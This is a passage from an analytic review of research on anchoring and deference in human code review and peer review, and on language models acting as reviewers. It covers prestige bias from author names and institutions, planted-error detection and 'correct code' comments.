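1 − (1 − 0.42) × (1 − 0.50) = 0.71

They caught 50%, a large apparent loss that anchoring may not explain. The calculation fails if ChatGPT mostly found faults that people also find easily. If unaided developers would have found everything on ChatGPT's list, the expected total would be 50% even without anchoring. Comparing the faults each group found would show how much of the gap is due to overlap.

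The researchers also conclude that developers looked mainly where the tool had pointed. The 24 unaided reviews commented on 484 different lines in total, compared with 371 for the reviews that started from ChatGPT's. However, everyone who reviewed a given program with ChatGPT's help received the same list and kept most of it, so their comments would have overlapped even if they had searched as widely as the unaided reviewers. The line counts are also only a rough guide to where people looked, because the researchers recorded activity in the code editor but did not track gaze.

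The complete review provides a cleaner test, and it suggests that a short, accurate list did not stop developers from searching for other issues. Unaided developers reported 7.7 issues. About two of these were planted faults, since each program had four on average and developers typically found half, which leaves between five and six other issues. Developers who started from the complete review kept its four planted faults and added 5.6 issues of their own, about the same number. This comparison is rough because it combines a median with averages. ChatGPT's list was twice as long and covered many minor points, so it may have left reviewers with less time or patience for anything else.

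The experiment also doesn't show how readily developers accept a wrong comment. They kept 89% of ChatGPT's issues on average (81% if one divides the average number kept by the average number raised), but nobody independently established how many of those issues were real. Only the invalid comments they kept would be evidence of deference, since a reviewer who keeps a valid comment is agreeing with it.

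The estimates are also imprecise because each condition had only 24 reviews. In the researchers' statistical model, starting from ChatGPT's review left the odds of catching a planted fault almost exactly unchanged, but the 95% confidence interval runs from half the odds to double. For a fault that unaided reviewers catch 50% of the time, that interval covers catch rates from 33% to 66% among reviewers who start from ChatGPT's review. Tufano and colleagues acknowledge that their study may be underpowered and call for replications.

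### What later studies add

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment directly. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (October 2026) still cites a controlled study with these findings as its main warning against trusting automated reviews too much. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (October 2026) lists automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice, among the subjects that need controlled studies.

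The finding about time has the most support. Engineers at Meta ran randomised trials of a tool that drafts a code fix in response to a reviewer's comment. According to *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025), reviews took longer when reviewers could see the fixes, because they felt responsible for checking them. The delay disappeared when Meta collapsed the fixes and showed them to reviewers only on request. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) likewise found, in a survey of 2,590 people at a large software company, that those who used AI for reviewing did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume of changes.

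Field data on deference are mixed. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, found that projects adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions made by AI agents and 56.5% of those made by people, which hardly suggests blind trust in the agents. The rate for agents is lower than the 89% in the experiment partly because adopting a suggestion changes the software, whereas leaving a comment in a review takes no effort. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026) describes one pattern of review in which a language model made a median of two comments, and in 75% of cases the human reviewers replied with a single comment before the review ended. The reviewers may have deferred to the model, but the changes may also have been simple.

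These studies concern newer tools than GPT-4, and a tool's quality affects what an experiment on anchoring can show. ChatGPT missed more than half of the planted faults in 2024, so reviewers had plenty left to find. When a tool misses only a few faults, those faults matter more and reviewers have less reason to search for them. The complete review came closest to this situation, but it included every fault the researchers had planted, so it could not show whether people would have caught an omission.

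### Earlier votes on the same change

An earlier reviewer's approval anchors the next reviewer differently from a list of faults, because it gives them nothing specific to check. The main evidence comes from records of ordinary reviews. *Review Dynamics and Their Impact on Software Quality* (Thongtanunam and Hassan, 2021) analysed 83,750 patches from OpenStack, a cloud computing platform, and Qt, the toolkit in Bosu's study. Reviewers in both projects vote on each patch and can see earlier votes and comments. They were more likely to approve a patch when a larger share of the earlier votes was positive, when there were fewer earlier comments, and when they had reviewed more of the same author's past work. Together, these and similar visible information predicted votes better than the patch's own characteristics did.

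Some reviewers said openly that they were following others. One OpenStack reviewer noted that a colleague had "already +1'd this patch as well" and so wrote "I will +2 it". But most of the association could arise without influence, because reviewers would each approve a good patch on their own. Measures such as the number of added lines capture little of what makes a patch good, so adjusting for them cannot rule out this explanation.

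Thongtanunam and Hassan also examined whether patches were more or less prone to defects depending on how often reviewers had voted the same way as earlier reviewers. They found a significant association, but defects were more strongly associated with the patch's characteristics and the overall amount of reviewing. They conclude that following earlier votes should not cause much concern about software quality. This is a little too reassuring, since a weak association in records like these could hide a stronger effect. If reviewers follow one another mainly on easy patches, which have few defects anyway, the harm on harder patches would be difficult to see.

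The earlier example of junior engineers' code gives an idea of what is lost when one vote merely follows another. There, one approval leaves a chance of a serious defect of about 18%. A second approval from someone who has examined the change independently lowers it to about 10%. If the second reviewer approves only because the first did, it stays at 18%, although the record shows two approvals. (Real reviewers tend to miss the same difficult defects, so a second independent review would help somewhat less than this.)

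### Scores and discussions in peer review

In peer review, reviewers often have to contend with their own first opinion. Many computer science conferences let reviewers revise their scores after authors reply to the reviews, but few reviewers do. At NeurIPS 2016, a large machine learning conference, about 10% of reviews changed score. Authors often complain that reviewers cling to their first impression.

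Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) tested this complaint in *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* with 108 researchers, most of them doctoral students. All of them reviewed the same invented paper about a tool that flags untrustworthy products in online shops. Half saw an animated graph in which the tool clearly improved on the baseline, and half saw the graph frozen on its first frame, where the improvement was negligible. After the second group submitted their scores, the experimenter pretended to discover a technical fault, had them reload the page and invited them to revise. Because the fault seemed to be technical, reviewers had no reason to penalise the authors for it. If they did not anchor on their first scores, their revised scores should match those of the group that saw the working graph from the start.

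The revised scores roughly matched those of the comparison group, which had seen the better result from the start. The average overall score rose from 5.5 to 5.9 on a ten-point scale, against 6.0 in the comparison group. The average score for how well the evidence supported the conclusions rose from 1.9 to 2.4 on a four-point scale, the same as in the comparison group. Only 15 of the 54 reviewers changed their overall score, but this closed three quarters of the gap. A low rate of revision is therefore weak evidence of anchoring, because even seeing the better result from the start raised the overall score by only half a point on average.

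The trial gives more convincing evidence that reviewers revised their evidence scores than that they revised their overall scores. Liu and colleagues measured each gap as the probability that a randomly chosen reviewer from the comparison group gave a higher score than one from the other group, where 0.5 means no difference. For the evidence score, this probability was 0.64 before revision and 0.49 after it. The 95% confidence interval for the second figure (0.38 to 0.59) excludes the first, so reviewers did revise this score. For the overall score, the probability fell from 0.59 to 0.50, but the interval (0.40 to 0.61) includes 0.59, so the data are compatible with no revision. The 13 reviewers with the least confidence in their own judgement ended about half a point below their counterparts, but that group is too small to support a conclusion. Reviewers may also revise more when an experimenter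 asks them personally than when a conference emails them.

Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Teplitskiy and colleagues (2019) in which 47% of reviewers changed their scores after seeing fictitious scores from other reviewers. This is the clearest evidence that another reviewer's opinion can alter a verdict, but it concerns scores and doesn't show whether reviewers then found more or fewer faults. Changing a score can also be sensible, since a reviewer who learns that two competent colleagues disagree with them has some reason to doubt their own judgement.

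Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020), in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, tested whether the first person to speak sways a discussion. Earlier studies of small groups had found that the first proposal predicted the group's decision, but in some of them people chose whether to speak first, and assertive people may win arguments whenever they speak. At ICML 2020, another large machine learning conference, the researchers selected 1,544 papers whose reviewers disagreed and whose outcome seemed uncertain. For a random half, they asked the most favourable reviewer to open the discussion and later asked the least favourable one to contribute. For the rest, they reversed the order. The reviewers did not know about the experiment.

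The requests worked fairly well. The most favourable reviewer opened 53% of the discussions in the group meant to have a favourable opening and 9% in the group meant to have an unfavourable one. The openers' initial scores averaged 4.0 and 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 6. The conference accepted 21% of the papers in the first group and 25% in the second, whereas the first group should have done better if the first speaker swayed the others. The difference is not significant, and its interval runs from 8 points in favour of an unfavourable opening to 1 point in favour of a favourable one. The requests changed who opened in only about 44% of cases, so the effect of actually having a favourable opener could be somewhat more than twice as large, but even then the advantage would be at most about 2 points.

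This result is more consistent with Teplitskiy's experiment than it may seem. By the time a discussion began at ICML, reviewers had submitted their own reviews and could read everyone else's, so the order of speaking determined only who argued first. The spread of scores on each paper shrank by about a fifth as reviewers moved towards one another, regardless of who opened the discussion. The trial suggests that the order of speaking matters little once people have formed and recorded a view. It does not show what would happen if a reviewer read a colleague's verdict before reading the paper.

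Convergence between reviewers is also a poor sign of accuracy. Stelmakh and colleagues describe a study by Hofer and colleagues (2000) in which pairs of reviewers assessed the quality of medical care. Discussion increased agreement within pairs but not between them. If it had moved reviewers toward the right answer, agreement between pairs should have increased too.

Reviewers can now also consult a language model before forming a view. In an experiment at ICML 2026, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) compared reviewers under a permissive policy on language model use with reviewers under a conservative one, across 940 papers that had both kinds of reviewer. The permissive policy led to slightly longer reviews but had little effect on scores, confidence or review quality. Because the experiment varied what reviewers were allowed to do, it cannot isolate the effect of reading a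 model's opinion first.

### Authors' notes and assurances

Reviewers usually learn the author's opinion of the work before anyone else's. The best-known evidence about its effect comes from Cisco, where 50 developers reviewed every change to a conferencing product over ten months ending in 2006. Smart Bear, which made the reviewing software, analysed 2,500 of the reviews. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* reports that the author added notes to guide reviewers through the change in about 15% of them, and that reviewers found almost no defects in these changes.

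There are two opposite explanations. Authors who explain their code step by step may notice and fix their own mistakes before anyone else looks. Or the notes may lead reviewers to check that the code does what the author says it does, without asking whether it should. Smart Bear read 300 of the about 375 annotated reviews (15% of 2,500) and favoured the first explanation, because reviewers often disputed the notes or raised problems elsewhere in the code. But these exchanges show only that some reviewers were still thinking. Nobody counted the defects left in the code afterwards, which would be needed to tell clean code from a lenient review.

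Mike Conley, who was planning research on the question, preferred the second explanation in *The Importance of First Impressions*, on mikeconley.ca. He compared the notes to a friend's interpretation of a difficult play, which is hard to put out of mind once heard. He also wanted to know how often reviewers found defects in the lines that authors had annotated, but the study does not give that figure, according to another post on mikeconley.ca. Jason Cohen, who ran the Cisco study, replied that the data were not experimental and that self-selection "might even be the entire story", because more thoughtful developers are probably more inclined to discuss their code. If self-selection is the entire story, the notes affect neither the author nor the reviewer.

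In *Research Proposal #1* (2010), also on mikeconley.ca, Conley outlined an experiment that could settle the matter. Some developers would review a change containing planted bugs with the author's notes, others would review it without them, and the bugs found by each group would be counted. Because both groups would review the same code, the author's self-checking and thoughtfulness could not explain a difference between them. There is no sign that he or anyone else has published such an experiment. More recent work on authors' descriptions relies on records and surveys. *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description* (Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli, 2026) found that a statement of what kind of feedback the author wanted was the best predictor of acceptance and of reviewers' engagement. This finding doesn't show whether such statements help reviewers find bugs, and authors who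 know what to ask for may also write better code.

Even Conley's experiment would not isolate the effect of the author's confidence. When he collected authors' notes from several open-source projects, he found explanations of what the code did and why, but also requests for advice and admissions of mistakes. A developer who commented on Conley's first post gave his own example of a note, which said that he was new to a language feature and might be "way off track". Such a note invites closer scrutiny. Because notes can both describe the code and indicate how sure the author is, averaging over all of them could hide opposite effects.

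No published experiment appears to vary only how confident an author sounds and then count the errors that human reviewers find. Such an experiment would give reviewers the same code and explanation, but one version would firmly assert that the change is correct and another would express doubt. A claim to have tested the code would need a separate condition, because it gives the reviewer evidence as well as reassurance. Chen and colleagues ran a similar experiment with model reviewers, varying the account of how carefully a recommender had checked, but their experiment has no counterpart with human reviewers.

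## Language models reviewing papers under changed author names

A language model can review the same paper thousands of times under different names without remembering the earlier versions, so researchers have run much larger experiments than any journal could. They give a model a paper with an author line, ask for a score, then change the author line and ask again in a fresh session. Nearly all of these experiments measure verdicts. In one, from August 2026, researchers also planted errors and counted how many the models reported.

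### University, career stage and publication record

Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025), in *Justice in Judgment*, had nine models review 252 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference that had accepted half of them and rejected the rest. They told the models to be very critical, list strengths and weaknesses, and give a rating from 1 to 10. Each version of a paper had a single invented author, from either one of eight highly ranked institutions, such as MIT or Tsinghua University, or one of eight lower-ranked ones, such as the University of Gondar in Ethiopia. Each institution had a man's and a woman's name, which gave 256 pairs of ratings to compare per paper.

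All nine models favoured the highly ranked institutions, but the preference was small. On the accepted papers, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite gave the higher rating to the stronger institution in 25% of comparisons, to the weaker one in 7%, and equal ratings in the rest. The figures were 15% and 6% for GPT-4o mini, and only 1.7% and 1.1% for Llama 3.1 70B. If unequal ratings usually differ by one point, the stronger institution's average advantage is about 0.18 points for Gemini, 0.09 for GPT-4o mini and less than 0.01 for Llama.

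Part of this may be a preference for certain countries, because Macharla Vasu and colleagues chose author names to match each institution's location, and three of the weaker institutions are in Africa. But they used the same German names for TU Munich and the University of Rostock. With Gemini, TU Munich beat weaker institutions in 26% of comparisons, while Rostock beat stronger ones in 11%. Rostock still did better than any other weaker institution, so the country probably mattered too.

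An author's personal record influenced ratings more than their university did. GPT-4o mini rated more than 40% of the accepted papers higher when the author had 100 publications at leading venues than when the author had none. Four of the models rated at least a quarter of the accepted papers higher when the author was a senior principal investigator than when the author was an undergraduate with the same name and affiliation. Human reviewers likewise reacted strongly to a laureate's name and hardly at all to a university's. The comparison also favours the personal record because the prompt stated it outright, while a model has to infer what an affiliation implies.

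Some reviews mention the affiliation. QwQ 32B, which writes out its reasoning, noted that one author was from MIT, "so maybe the work is more likely to be rigorous". Gemini wrote that an affiliation with the University of Lagos raised a concern about resources. QwQ also remarked that an affiliation with Savannah State University should not affect the review, then gave the paper a 7. It had given the same paper an 8 under Tsinghua's name. Macharla Vasu and colleagues chose these passages as illustrations, and they also found a few papers that got higher ratings under the weaker institution's name. Still, the MIT remark suggests that QwQ used affiliation as evidence of rigour, which a reviewer can check in the paper itself.

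### Preferences that the stated score conceals

When a language model states a rating, it first assigns a probability to each possible number. The stated rating, which Macharla Vasu and colleagues call the hard rating, is the most probable one. They also calculated a soft rating, the average of all possible ratings weighted by their probabilities:

soft rating = Σ r × P(r), for r from 1 to 10

Suppose that under one affiliation a model gives a 10% probability to a 6, 60% to a 7 and 30% to an 8. Its soft rating is 7.2. Under another affiliation the probabilities are 20%, 60% and 20%, so the soft rating is 7.0. The stated rating is 7 both times, so the difference appears only in the soft rating.

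Differences of this kind were very common. Ministral 8B gave both institutions the same stated rating in 94% of comparisons on accepted papers. Its soft ratings favoured the stronger institution in 69% and the weaker one in 27%. Macharla Vasu and colleagues suggest that training models to behave acceptably may have hidden the preference without removing it.

Rounding is a simpler explanation. Soft ratings have two decimal places, so they tie much less often than whole numbers and will produce more winners even if the preference is no stronger. Calculating how often the stronger institution wins when the two ratings differ would test this, and the published percentages allow that calculation for the seven models with soft ratings.

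| Model (accepted papers) | Stated ratings that differ | Of these, stronger institution higher | Soft ratings that differ | Of these, stronger institution higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 5.8% | 74% | 95.2% | 72% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 23.1% | 59% | 97.3% | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.5% | 56% | 87.5% | 60% |
| Mistral Small | 19.5% | 72% | 95.1% | 69% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 22.2% | 58% | 97.1% | 55% |
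| QwQ 32B | 32.5% | 70% | 79.5% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.8% | 61% | 84.5% | 67% |

In five of the seven models, the soft ratings favor the stronger institution slightly less than the stated ratings do. They show roughly the same preference in many more comparisons. A percentage of wins also doesn't measure the size of the difference, since a soft rating of 7.01 beats one of 7.00. An editor who asks for one score per paper would rarely notice such a small difference. It would matter more to someone who averages many reviews of each paper or uses soft ratings to rank submissions.

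### No name, an unknown name and a famous name

In most of the human trials, reviewers saw either the real author's name or none. The experiments on models can separate the effect of seeing any name from the effect of seeing a famous one.

Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) tested this on economics papers in *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*. They first had four models rate 1,220 anonymised papers and found that the ratings roughly followed the rank of the journal that had published each paper. They then presented 330 of the papers once without an author and once under each of ten names of the world's most prominent economists, ten invented names and six universities, for 8,910 ratings per model. The scale ran from 1 (definite rejection) to 6 (accept as is). The table gives the change in rating from the anonymous version and, for comparison, the gap between papers from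 journals ranked 51 to 75 and papers from the top 25.

| | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prominent man | +0.39 | +0.03 | +0.40 | +0.23 |
| Prominent woman | +0.29 | −0.04 | +0.35 | +0.18 |
| Invented man | +0.09 | −0.05 | +0.01 | +0.03 |
| Invented woman | +0.10 | −0.08 | +0.03 | +0.04 |
| MIT | +0.22 | +0.12 | +0.12 | +0.11 |
| Chulalongkorn University, Thailand | +0.03 | −0.15 | −0.08 | −0.02 |
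| Journal ranked 51–75 instead of 1–25 | −0.30 | −0.35 | −0.49 | −0.09 |

A prominent economist's name helped a lot with three of the four models, and for GPT-4o mini and Llama its effect was larger than the gap between the two groups of journals. Claude did not respond to famous names, but it did respond to MIT. Invented names made little difference. Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe the effect of invented names as indistinguishable from zero, but for GPT-4o mini both estimates are statistically significant, so roughly a quarter of the benefit of a prominent man's name may come from having any name at all.

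Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prestige over merit*, found that the mere presence of a name played a larger role. They gave GPT-4o mini ten papers from *PNAS*, a leading multidisciplinary journal, with three or four each from the physical, biological and social sciences. They paired 40 invented names with Harvard, Stanford and a much less prestigious public university in each one's state. The model assessed every paper under every pairing 50 times in each of five tasks, two as an editor and three as a reviewer. Including 500 assessments of anonymous versions per task, it gave 402,500 responses.

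As a reviewer, the model recommended rejection in 6.7% of all cases and 8.2% of anonymous ones. Howell and colleagues estimate that revealing the author lowered the rejection rate by 1.7 percentage points, about a quarter of the overall rate. Their regression has separate terms for prestige, sex and race, so this figure applies to a white man at Harvard or Stanford. The estimated reduction is still 1.2 points for a white man at one of the less prestigious universities, so most of the effect came from showing an author at all.

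The estimate is also less certain than the published standard error suggests, because Howell and colleagues grouped responses by author name and all the anonymous ones fall into a single group. An 8.2% rejection rate in 500 anonymous trials is only 41 rejections. If these were spread evenly over the ten papers, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 6% to 11%, which includes the overall rate. The interval would be narrower if one or two papers accounted for most of the rejections.

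The evidence on prestige is stronger for quality scores than for rejections. Papers from the less prestigious universities scored about 1.0% lower when the model acted as editor and 0.6% lower when it acted as reviewer, which is at most one point on a 100-point scale. The editor's penalty appeared in all three fields and remained significant after a strict correction for multiple testing. The reviewer recommended rejecting these papers 0.5 percentage points more often (p = 0.045). The abstract of the first version, *Prestige over Merit* (2025), reported a significantly higher risk of rejection for them, but the revision describes such effects as smaller and mostly fragile. One rejection effect remained significant after the correction. The rejection rate for women relative to men was 1.6 percentage points higher at the less prestigious universities than at the prestigious ones.

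Reviews contained about 8.5 comments on average, and a less prestigious affiliation raised this by only about 0.1%. The senior title at Microsoft also hardly changed the number of comments. In both cases, the count does not measure whether the comments identified real faults. Howell and colleagues asked for scores, comments and recommendations in separate requests, so the comments could not have influenced the scores.

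In another experiment in the same paper, Howell and colleagues tested what a model associates with a university by asking GPT-4.1 nano, a related small model, to invent CVs for the same names and affiliations. The CVs for authors at the less prestigious universities listed about 63% fewer publications and were much less likely to include tenure, although tenure is actually more common at less research-intensive institutions. If a model uses affiliation as evidence of quality, some of the base rates it relies on may be wrong.

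A lesser-known affiliation can be better or worse than none, depending on the model. Macharla Vasu and colleagues set an acceptance threshold for four of their models, then counted how many decisions changed when they added an author to an anonymous paper. For QwQ 32B, adding a highly ranked institution turned 21.4% of rejections into acceptances, and adding a lower-ranked one turned 17.5%. With the two DeepSeek models, adding either kind of institution turned more acceptances into rejections than the reverse. Only Gemini showed the pattern one might expect, with strong institutions increasing acceptances overall and weak ones reducing them. The difference between strong and weak institutions was 2 to 7 percentage points in every model.

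### Planted errors under prestigious and obscure affiliations

In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) measured detection as well as scores. He tested two open-weight models that can read images, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral Large, on 165 ICLR 2026 submissions written after both models were trained. Recent papers were a sensible choice because GPT-4o mini had recognised who really wrote six of the ten *PNAS* papers until Howell and colleagues reworded the titles and abstracts.

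Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 of the papers. In one, the abstract gives a 2.5-fold speed-up, but the results give 2.25. In another, a method "significantly outperforms the baseline" despite a p-value of 0.08. Other errors reverse a trend or contradict a figure. He left the conflicting evidence in place so that a careful reader could find each error. He then presented every paper without authors, with highly ranked institutions, or with invented institutions whose names sounded small and obscure. The models reviewed each version three times with the figures and three times without them.

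When asked for an ordinary review, the models reported 12.1% of the planted errors. The rate varied widely by error type. Pixtral caught about 70% of the invalid statistical claims, Qwen caught 1% to 3% of the altered numbers, and neither model caught any reversed trends. Supplying the figures made detection worse, even though some errors could be found only by looking at the figures. Half of the reviews written without the figures still described figures.

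In a second version of the prompt, Alharbi told the models to check numbers in the abstract against the results and tables, and claims about figures against the images. Detection rose to 22.2%, an odds ratio of 2.05. The models could evidently find many errors that they did not report when asked for an ordinary review. Alharbi used the instruction only on papers with planted errors and did not report false alarms, so it is unclear whether it improved the models' reading or only made them more willing to mention a suspicion.

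Affiliations had no measurable effect on error detection. Compared with papers without authors, the odds ratio for catching an error was 1.09 for prestigious institutions (p = 0.19) and 1.04 for obscure ones (p = 0.49). If deference had reduced detection, the odds ratio for prestigious institutions would be below 1. The p-values imply 95% confidence intervals of roughly 0.96 to 1.24 for prestigious institutions and 0.93 to 1.16 for obscure ones. Based on the first interval, a model that catches 12.1% of errors without seeing an affiliation would catch between 11.7% and 14.6% when shown a prestigious one.

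This result is much more precise than any from the human trials, because each condition includes 3,480 judgements of whether a model caught an error. The interval should probably be somewhat wider, because Alharbi's analysis allows for repeated reviews of the same error but not for the fact that the two or three errors in each paper share reviews. In the worst case, this would widen the interval by about 60% and lower its bottom end to about 10.9%. The wider interval would still rule out a loss of a quarter of the errors caught, which the medical trials could not. The same analysis easily detected the effects of the verification instruction and the figures.

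The low detection rate also limits the result in another way, as it did in the surgeons' trial. A prestigious affiliation can lower detection only if the model would otherwise have checked the passage, and models that describe figures they have not received check little, whoever the author is. Reversed trends could not show a drop in detection because it was already zero. The result therefore rests mainly on conspicuous errors, such as a claim of significance beside a p-value of 0.08, where a reviewer has least reason to give the author the benefit of the doubt. A model that carefully worked through an argument might still stop early or excuse an odd step when the author was eminent, but Alharbi's experiment can't test this because its reviewers rarely worked through anything.

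The detection rate is approximate. Pixtral decided whether each review had found each error, and a human check of 63 of these decisions confirmed 92% of them. If Pixtral was wrong equally often about errors it marked as found and errors it marked as missed, the true rate with the ordinary prompt would be about 18% rather than the measured 12%. Pixtral also proposed the errors and was one of the two reviewers, which may have helped it outperform Qwen. These problems should not favour one affiliation over another, but random mistakes in Pixtral's decisions would make a real difference between affiliations look smaller.

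### Why the scores barely moved

Alharbi found almost no effect on scores either. Qwen's average was 7.44 with prestigious institutions, 7.43 without authors and 7.38 with obscure institutions. Pixtral's averages were 7.13, 7.11 and 7.08. Alharbi concludes that there was no affiliation bias, which seems to contradict the other experiments.

The contradiction is smaller than it looks, because the experiments report their results differently. In Alharbi's experiment, the gap between prestigious and obscure institutions was 0.06 points for Qwen and 0.05 for Pixtral. If differing ratings usually differ by one point, as assumed earlier, the open-weight models tested by Macharla Vasu and colleagues had average gaps of about 0.005 to 0.13 points. Alharbi's figures fall in the middle of that range. Counting wins reveals a small but consistent preference that is hard to see in an average, but it also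 makes a tiny preference look important.

Both of Alharbi's models also gave nearly every paper the same score. Human reviewers at the conference had given the clearly rejected papers an average of 3.4 and the clearly accepted ones 6.8. When the models received the papers without figures or author names, their averages for every group were between 7.0 and 7.2. If a large difference in quality moves the score by at most 0.2 points, an affiliation is unlikely to move it much. A gap of 0.05 is therefore not trivial relative to that range.

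A model's review scores can be informative even when they differ little. In *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, Lu, Luo and Yu (2026) had GPT-4o referee finance conference papers. Its overall scores had a standard deviation of only 2.4 on a scale from 0 to 100, but papers that scored one standard deviation higher were 44% more likely to appear in a top finance journal within two years. That estimate is imprecise because only 18 of the 276 papers appeared in one. The model saw the real authors' names, and Lu and colleagues found that the authors' standing did not explain why its scores predicted publication. The scores therefore reflected more than who wrote the papers, but the names may still have affected them, since nobody compared the same paper under different names.

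Alharbi's obscure institutions were invented, which may also have weakened the contrast. An invented university has an unfamiliar name but no poor reputation in the model's training data. In the economics experiment, papers under invented names did about as well as anonymous ones, and papers attributed to a real university received the largest penalties. Alharbi acknowledges that using invented institutions is a limitation. He also varied institutions but left out famous individuals and publication records, which had the largest effects elsewhere.

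The models' age is a weaker explanation. Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral are old by late 2026, but so are all the models in the three experiments that found an effect. Differences between individual models probably matter more than age, though small samples make them hard to establish. *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a significant advantage for MIT over a less prestigious university with Gemini 2.0 Flash (0.60 points) and Llama, but not with Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.23) or GPT-4o mini (0.10). The interval for Claude runs from −0.13 to 0.59, so the true effect could be almost as large as the estimate for Gemini. The experiment also varied the journal's prestige, which had nearly six times the effect of the institution's. A journal's name may have more influence because it implies that other reviewers have already approved the work.

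The studies also differ in the field and quality of the papers they used. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Peer Review in Transplantation Research*, found little affiliation bias in open-source models, but the models' accept-or-reject decisions were also inaccurate. Like Alharbi's result, this would be expected from reviewers that respond weakly to everything. Howell and colleagues used papers that a selective journal had already published, and they expect status to matter more for papers closer to rejection. Their own results fit this expectation. As an editor, the model rejected 10% of submissions, all of them in biology, and the author's identity changed this rate by only a few hundredths of a percentage point. This would happen if the model rejected one of the ten papers almost every time and the other nine almost never, leaving few decisions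 close enough for a name to change.

### Newer models

The models in these experiments are far behind current ones. Better models might be influenced less by author names because they can judge the work itself, or more because they know more about authors and make better use of the information in a prompt.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Open Review?*, tested two recent models from OpenAI (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and three from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5). Each model rated 600 submissions to ICLR 2026 four times, once with no author named and once each with an author of low, middling or high reputation. Moving from low to high reputation raised the rating by 0.2 to 0.6 points in four of the five models, including 0.5 points in Claude Opus 5. The conference's scale runs from 0 to 10 in steps of two, so if the models used that scale, a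 rise of 0.5 would be equivalent to a quarter of the papers moving up one step.

So an author's reputation still affects newer models' reviews. The effect Zhao and colleagues found is several times larger than Alharbi's, but this doesn't show that newer models are more biased, because Zhao and colleagues used a much stronger cue than a university's name. They described the eminent author as a senior researcher, well known in the field, with more than 100,000 citations. That description may also have implied that the review should take reputation into account. Testing an older model with the same descriptions would show how much of the difference comes from the wording.

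Zhao and colleagues also examined human ratings of more than 18,000 submissions to the same conference. Authors from prestigious institutions scored higher, and the gap was slightly larger when a preprint had made their identity public before the review. Institutions made the most difference to a paper's chances of acceptance when it was borderline, and almost none when it was very good or very bad. The data are observational, and authors who post preprints may differ in other ways. Still, the pattern supports the idea that the results of different experiments depend partly on how many borderline papers they included.

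No published experiment appears to have tested the frontier models of 2026 by varying authors' names on papers with planted errors. Zhao and colleagues measured only ratings. Other researchers have tested newer AI reviewers on planted errors, and the detection rates were much higher than those in Alharbi's study. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), two systems that each made a single call to a language model, without tools, caught 57.8% of 45 false or distorted citations planted in machine learning papers. SKEPTHICAL, a system that retrieves and reads the cited papers, caught 53.3%. In astrophysics, SKEPTHICAL caught 46.7% and no other system caught more than 26.7%. Detection rates were lower there partly because a reader who knew the field could reject fewer of the errors without opening the cited paper.

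Reviewers that catch about half of the errors would make a better test of deference. Alharbi's reviewers caught 17% on average over two prompts. At that rate, an experiment with as many judgements as Alharbi collected, treated as independent, has an 80% chance of detecting a fall of about 15% in the number of errors caught. If reviewers normally catch half, the same experiment could detect a fall of about 7%. The errors should also include some that a respectful reader might excuse, such as an unexplained step in a proof, and the experiment should include error-free versions under every name. A model can produce all of these reviews in a few days, so the experiment is much easier to run than one with human reviewers.

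## Language models told that an expert has endorsed an answer

An endorsement should influence a reviewer more than an author's name does, because it supplies the conclusion the reviewer would otherwise have to reach. Experiments on models that judge code support this. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) used 200 programming-contest problems in each of five languages, with one correct and one incorrect solution per problem, both written by human contestants. The researchers replaced the existing comments with their own and asked six models whether the code was correct. Some comments described the code's author as an expert or a beginner, some read "correct code", and some misdescribed what the code was supposed to do.

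The table shows how GPT-4o judged the Python solutions. The last two columns apply the standard signal detection formulas to the first two.

| Comment added | Wrong solutions judged wrong | Correct solutions judged wrong | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 15% | 1.4 | 0.35 |
| Author is an expert | 61% | 15% | 1.3 | 0.37 |
| Author is a beginner | 71% | 20% | 1.4 | 0.14 |
| "Correct code" | 51% | 8% | 1.4 | 0.70 |
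| Wrong description of the task | 83% | 40% | 1.2 | −0.33 |

Claiming expertise made almost no difference, but the words "correct code" made GPT-4o miss 12 more wrong solutions in every hundred. They also halved its false alarms, so it became more reluctant to reject code but could still separate good code from bad as well as before. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed the same pattern, and its d', which measures that ability, was 1.2 without the comment and 1.3 with it. These figures measure only the models' verdicts, not whether they identified the bugs.

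Moon and colleagues also had Gemini 2.0 Flash write test cases before judging. This reduced the number of wrong solutions it missed because of the "correct code" comment from 12 in a hundred to 7, but its accuracy on uncommented code fell from 72% to 67%.

### From fake references to questions with known answers

Researchers measure the effect of an endorsement by asking a model a question with a known answer, then asking it again with an added line that attributes a wrong answer to some source. If they then change only the source's rank, any further change in accuracy must come from the rank and not from the suggestion.

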